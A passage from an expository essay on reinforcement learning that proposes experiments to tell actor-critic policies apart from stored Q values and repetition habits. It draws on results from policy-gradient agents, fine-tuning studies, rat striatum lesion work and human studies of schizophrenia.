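Longer runs would add a complication, because each update changes what the agent does next. In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues compared baselines that gave the updates the same mean and variance. Their agents learned by natural policy gradient on a task with three actions, worth 1, 0.7 and 0. With the lower baseline, agents settled quickly on one action, in some runs the one worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action. Chung and colleagues call these committal and non-committal learning. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*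 (2023) cites earlier suggestions that baselines may matter more for making learning less committal than for reducing noise. After devaluation, a saved critic is a very high baseline, so it discourages the agent from repeating whatever it has just done.

In a task with several steps, of the kind Fox and Loewenstein recommend, the experimenter also has to measure the right action. In the version where the rat presses and then eats, the saved critic still assigns a full tray a value of about 0.98 after the pellet has become worthless. The first press so produces an error of 0.9 × 0.98 − 0.86 = 0.02, which makes pressing very slightly stronger. The negative error comes only when the rat eats.

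### Does a saved critic help in practice?

Engineers have resumed training with old and new critics many times, though for other reasons. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) suggests that preserving the critic's knowledge might in principle make retraining an agent on earlier tasks efficient, but does not test this. *Continual World* (2021) describes the opposite case, in which a critic that has forgotten a task must learn from scratch when the task returns.

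Wołczyk and colleagues' 2024 experiments show how fragile a stored policy is once learning resumes. For the dungeon game NetHack, they started with a network that had learned by imitating a rule-based program and so had no trained critic. They first trained its value head for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen. When they then trained the network by reinforcement learning with nothing to protect its old skills, its score fell from over 5,000 to 647, below the 776 of a network trained from scratch. With a penalty for departing from the original policy, the score rose to 10,588. Training the critic first was evidently not enough to protect what the policy had stored, so an experimenter who wants to study it should keep the resumed training very short.

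An earlier experiment comes closer to comparing a saved critic with a blank one. In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) trained SAC agents on 100 pairs of simulated robot tasks, one task after the other. Agents started the second task with the old actor, the old critic, both or neither. The researchers measured forward transfer, the share of the possible improvement over a fresh agent that came from keeping the old networks. If a fresh agent succeeded 60 per cent of the time across training, an agent with a score of 0.20 would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Agents that kept the critic scored 0.20, and those that kept the actor scored 0.06.

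In those runs each network got a new output layer for the second task. When each network kept its old output layer as well, the critic's score fell to 0.15, the actor's rose to 0.12, and the old critic slowed learning in 19 pairs instead of 5. The critic's output layer turns features into values, so most of the critic's usefulness seems to come from its features, and its old values may slow learning. They would slow it even more after devaluation.

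Later results are mixed. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, gave the same pretrained robot policy either a pretrained Q network or a random one. On six tasks, pretraining the Q network brought little or no improvement and sometimes did harm. They attribute this to the pretrained network estimating the reward the old policy would earn, not what the improved policy will earn. Their agent also uses Q to pick among candidate actions, so it never becomes a frozen actor. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) reports that a random critic gives a pretrained actor poor learning signals. This problem may not last long, since *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a fresh critic already had a substantial and generally helpful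 influence during a warm-up that took 0.5 per cent of training.

These studies measure how useful a saved critic is for further learning, which does not show what the actor itself had stored. None of them devalued an outcome.

### Pair options from different contexts

Another test needs no further learning. Suppose an agent learns in two contexts, one with options worth 10 and 9 and the other with options worth 2 and 1. The experimenter then pairs the option worth 9 with the one worth 2 for the first time and does not show the agent the outcome of its choice.

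An agent with stored Q values takes the option worth 9. The entropy-regularised actor makes the same kind of mistake as it did with levers from two boxes. With τ = 0.25, its preferences in each context are 2 and −2. Its preference for the option worth 2 is therefore 4 higher than for the option worth 9, and it takes the option worth 2 98 per cent of the time.

This prediction holds only if the preferences in each context are centred on the same number, as they are when ordinary gradient training starts from a table of zeros. Adding 5 to both preferences in context A, for example, would leave the actor's behaviour there unchanged, but the 9 would then have a preference of 3 and would beat the 2. The actor must also carry each option's preference into the new pair. A table has no entry for a new pair, and a neural network might respond to it in some other way. A choice of the 2 is therefore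 good evidence against stored Q, but a choice of the 9 is weaker evidence for it.

A repetition habit would also favour the 2, because during training the agent took the 2 on about 98 per cent of its trials in B and the 9 on about 2 per cent of its trials in A. The test can separate stored Q from the other two accounts, but it can't separate an actor from a repetition habit.

### What people do when contexts mix

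Gold and colleagues ran a version of this test in 2012 with healthy volunteers and people with schizophrenia (*Mechanisms Underlying Motivational Dysfunction in Schizophrenia*). Participants learned to choose the correct landscape picture in each of four pairs. The correct picture won money on 90 or 80 per cent of trials in two of the pairs, and avoided a loss equally often in the other two. Participants then chose between pictures from different pairs without feedback.

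The critical choice was between the picture that most often won and the picture that most often avoided a loss. *Probabalistic reinforcement learning impairments predict negative symptom severity and risk for conversion* used the same task with young people at high risk of psychosis. It explains that both pictures usually produce a positive prediction error, but only the winning one requires a representation of positive value. Each picture is the better one in its own pair, so an actor should choose each about half the time, whereas a stored-Q agent should choose the winning one.

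Healthy participants chose the winner significantly more often than patients did. Patients with severe negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation, did not prefer the winner. Gold and colleagues fitted a model combining an actor-critic with Q-learning. According to *COMPASS*, patients with severe negative symptoms had lower values for the parameter reflecting their ability to compare gains with avoided losses. *Impaired expected value computations coupled with overreliance on stimulus-response learning in schizophrenia* (Hernaus, Gold and colleagues, 2018) develops the same idea.

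However, the patients with severe negative symptoms had also learned less well from the frequent gains in the first place, though they learned normally to avoid losses. This suggests a simpler explanation, because patients who had not learned which picture won would have had no reason to prefer it later, whatever kind of store they used. The link with motivation is uncertain too. *Deficits in reinforcement learning but no link to apathy* tested 64 patients and 19 controls and found no such link. A larger study, *Value representation in youth psychopathology*, examined 708 young people, 292 of them at high risk of psychosis. Groups performed about equally well overall, but among those at risk and those with other disorders, participants with stronger negative symptoms were less likely to repeat a choice that had just brought a gain.

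Healthy people don't always behave like stored-Q agents either. In the 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people tended to prefer the less punishing option, which lost money on 25 per cent of trials, to the less rewarding one, which won money on 25 per cent. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, by Klein and colleagues (2017), also found that people's choices in new pairings fitted values learned relative to each option's original partner.

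These results are consistent with each other if people keep part of the level of value. Suppose an option's score in a new pair is its distance from the average of its old pair plus a fraction c of that average. If the stake is 1 and the two options in a pair are mirror images, Gold's frequent winner scores 0.4 + 0.5c and the frequent loss avoider scores 0.4 − 0.5c, so any positive c produces a preference for the winner. In Palminteri's comparison, the winning option scores −0.25 + 0.5c and the losing option scores 0.25 − 0.5c, so the losing option scores higher whenever c is below 0.5. A person with c = 0.3 would therefore look like a stored-Q agent in Gold's task and like an actor in Palminteri's.

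The pairing of 9 with 2 is more demanding. The 9 scores −0.5 + 9.5c and the 2 scores 0.5 + 1.5c, so a person chooses the 2 only if c is below one eighth. An experimenter could estimate c by varying the distance between contexts, which would be more informative than just choosing between the accounts. The same series of pairs would suit a frozen PPO actor, but this is still only a proposal.

### Equalise practice and vary reward

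An experiment can distinguish an actor from a repetition habit only if it breaks the usual link between reward and practice. Agents take rewarding actions more often during ordinary training, so both accounts predict a strong tendency to take those actions afterward. Forced choices break the link because only one lever works on each training trial, and the experimenter decides which. The agent then chooses freely in a test during which it does not learn.

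In one condition, the agent presses each lever equally often, but the left lever earns a reward of 1 and the right lever earns 0.5. In another, both levers earn 1, but the agent has to press the left one on 80 per cent of trials. Each learner starts with no preference.

| Learner | Equal practice, left earns more | More practice on left, equal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition habit | No preference | Prefers left |
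| Stored-Q agent | Prefers left | No preference |
| Actor with corrected updates and an accurate critic | Prefers left | No preference |
| Actor with uncorrected updates and no baseline | Prefers left | Prefers left |

The last row shows why the experiment needs care. The policy gradient theorem averages over actions that the policy chooses, but forced choices come from the experimenter's schedule, which makes the data off-policy. The actor's update for left is proportional to δ(x(left) − π(left)), as in the example of the punished choice. If both levers earn 1 and the actor has no baseline, δ is always 1. With left forced on 80 per cent of trials, the average change is proportional to 0.8 − π(left), so the actor's preference moves until it chooses left 80 per cent of the time. An experimenter could mistake this copying of the schedule for a repetition habit.

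The usual correction is an importance weight. The experimenter multiplies each update by

π(a|s)/μ(a|s)

where μ is the probability that the schedule selects the action. If the actor would choose left 88 per cent of the time but the schedule selects each lever half the time, a left press gets a weight of 0.88/0.5 = 1.76 and a right press gets 0.12/0.5 = 0.24. The weighted average is the one the theorem requires. The baseline cancels again, and practice alone no longer moves the preferences on average.

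With PPO, this correction can prevent the actor from learning. If the experimenter uses the schedule's probabilities in PPO's clipped ratio, the ratio starts at 1.76 for left and 0.24 for right, already beyond the limits of 1.2 and 0.8. When left earns more, the gradient is then zero for both actions, so the actor's probabilities don't change. An actor that starts at even odds learns only until it reaches the 60 per cent limit from the earlier PPO example. Running the experiment with an unclipped policy gradient method would be simpler.

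Forced choices also make it less likely that a preference seen in the test began as an accident, because they break the cycle to which Chung and colleagues trace the lock-in of poor actions. In that cycle, a bad update makes the agent sample badly, and the bad samples cause more bad updates. Chung and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a single choice, sampling every action often enough at each step guarantees convergence.

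Nebe and colleagues have already run experiments in people that varied practice independently of value. For policy gradient agents, the full design with corrected updates is still a proposal. The stored-Q and actor accounts make the same predictions under this design, so an experimenter would also need to pair options from different contexts.

### Remove the critic at different stages

If one part of the brain is a critic and another is an actor, silencing them at different times should have different effects. Silencing the critic during learning should leave a lasting gap in what the animal knows, while silencing it afterwards should have no effect. Silencing the actor should impair performance at any time, and if it is silenced throughout learning, it should learn nothing.

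Atallah, Lopez-Paniagua and colleagues carried out this experiment on rats in *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2007). The rats chose between two arms of a Y-shaped maze, where one odour marked food and another marked no food. They had three training sessions of 20 trials each and then a test. The researchers injected one of two drugs through implanted tubes into either the ventral striatum, which many researchers identify with the critic, or the dorsal striatum, which many identify with the actor. One drug, muscimol, temporarily silences neurons, which is roughly like deleting a network. The other, AP-5, blocks a major form of change at synapses, which is roughly like freezing a network's weights.

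| Muscimol injection | Prediction if ventral is critic and dorsal is actor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ventral, during learning | Lasting deficit | Lasting deficit |
| Ventral, at test | No deficit | Mild deficit |
| Dorsal, during learning | Lasting deficit | Recovery once drug-free |
| Dorsal, at test | Severe deficit | Mild deficit |

Surprisingly, rats whose dorsal striatum was silent during training chose correctly on only 54 per cent of trials in the third session, but on 83 per cent in the drug-free test. They matched the control rats on the first five test trials, at 87 per cent, so they had not relearned the task during the test. AP-5 in the dorsal striatum during training had no significant effect, while AP-5 in the ventral striatum caused a lasting deficit.

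The ventral striatum behaved partly like a critic, since learning depended on it. But it also contributed to performance, which a discarded critic cannot do. The dorsal striatum contributed to performance, as an actor would, but the rats learned without it. Atallah and colleagues propose that the ventral striatum is a "director", which learns what the task requires and guides the dorsal striatum without training it. They assign the critic's role to dopamine neurons. The experiment supports a separation between learning and performance, but it does not show that the dorsal striatum stores a policy as the actor in an actor-critic agent does.

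The mild effect of silencing the dorsal striatum after normal training needs another explanation. Atallah and colleagues suggest that consistent performance strengthens a direct link between stimulus and response in the cortex, independently of reward, which is close to the repetition account. However, they did not devalue the food, and they acknowledge that they can't say how far the behaviour was habitual.

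The rats with a silent dorsal striatum also provide an unplanned version of the equal-practice experiment. By the third session they were still choosing the two odours almost equally often, so a habit based purely on repetition would have left them near chance in the test. Their strong preference for the rewarded odour must have come from something sensitive to reward. This group had only six rats, but a further experiment makes it less likely that exposure to the odours with and without food was enough to produce the preference. Rats that had only this exposure, and had made no choices, were later correct on just 55 per cent of their first five trials.

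For a PPO agent, removing the critic is informative only during training. The nearest result for an artificial agent comes from Wołczyk and colleagues' 2022 robot experiments. When they carried over the old critic but let only its output layer learn, forward transfer fell to −1.29, and the agent did worse than a fresh one on all 100 pairs of tasks. On a task where the fresh agent averaged 60 per cent, that score would correspond to an average of about 8 per cent for the agent with the old critic. They explain that a SAC actor depends on its critic at every update, so a critic that can't adapt limits learning in both networks.

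Losing the critic should harm a PPO agent less, because it can also learn from the rewards it collects. Engineers could test this by saving copies of one agent at several points in training, deleting the critic from each copy and letting the copies continue training with no baseline. On average, the deletion would not change each copy's next update. Where rewards are positive, though, copies that lost the critic early should be more likely to repeat actions they have already tried. Chung and colleagues tested two actions worth 1 and 0 with a baseline of −1, and found that 5, 14 or 22 per cent of 100 runs settled on the worse action, depending on the step size. Copies that lost their critic early should therefore end up with more varied preferences than copies that lost it late, including preferences between actions of equal worth.
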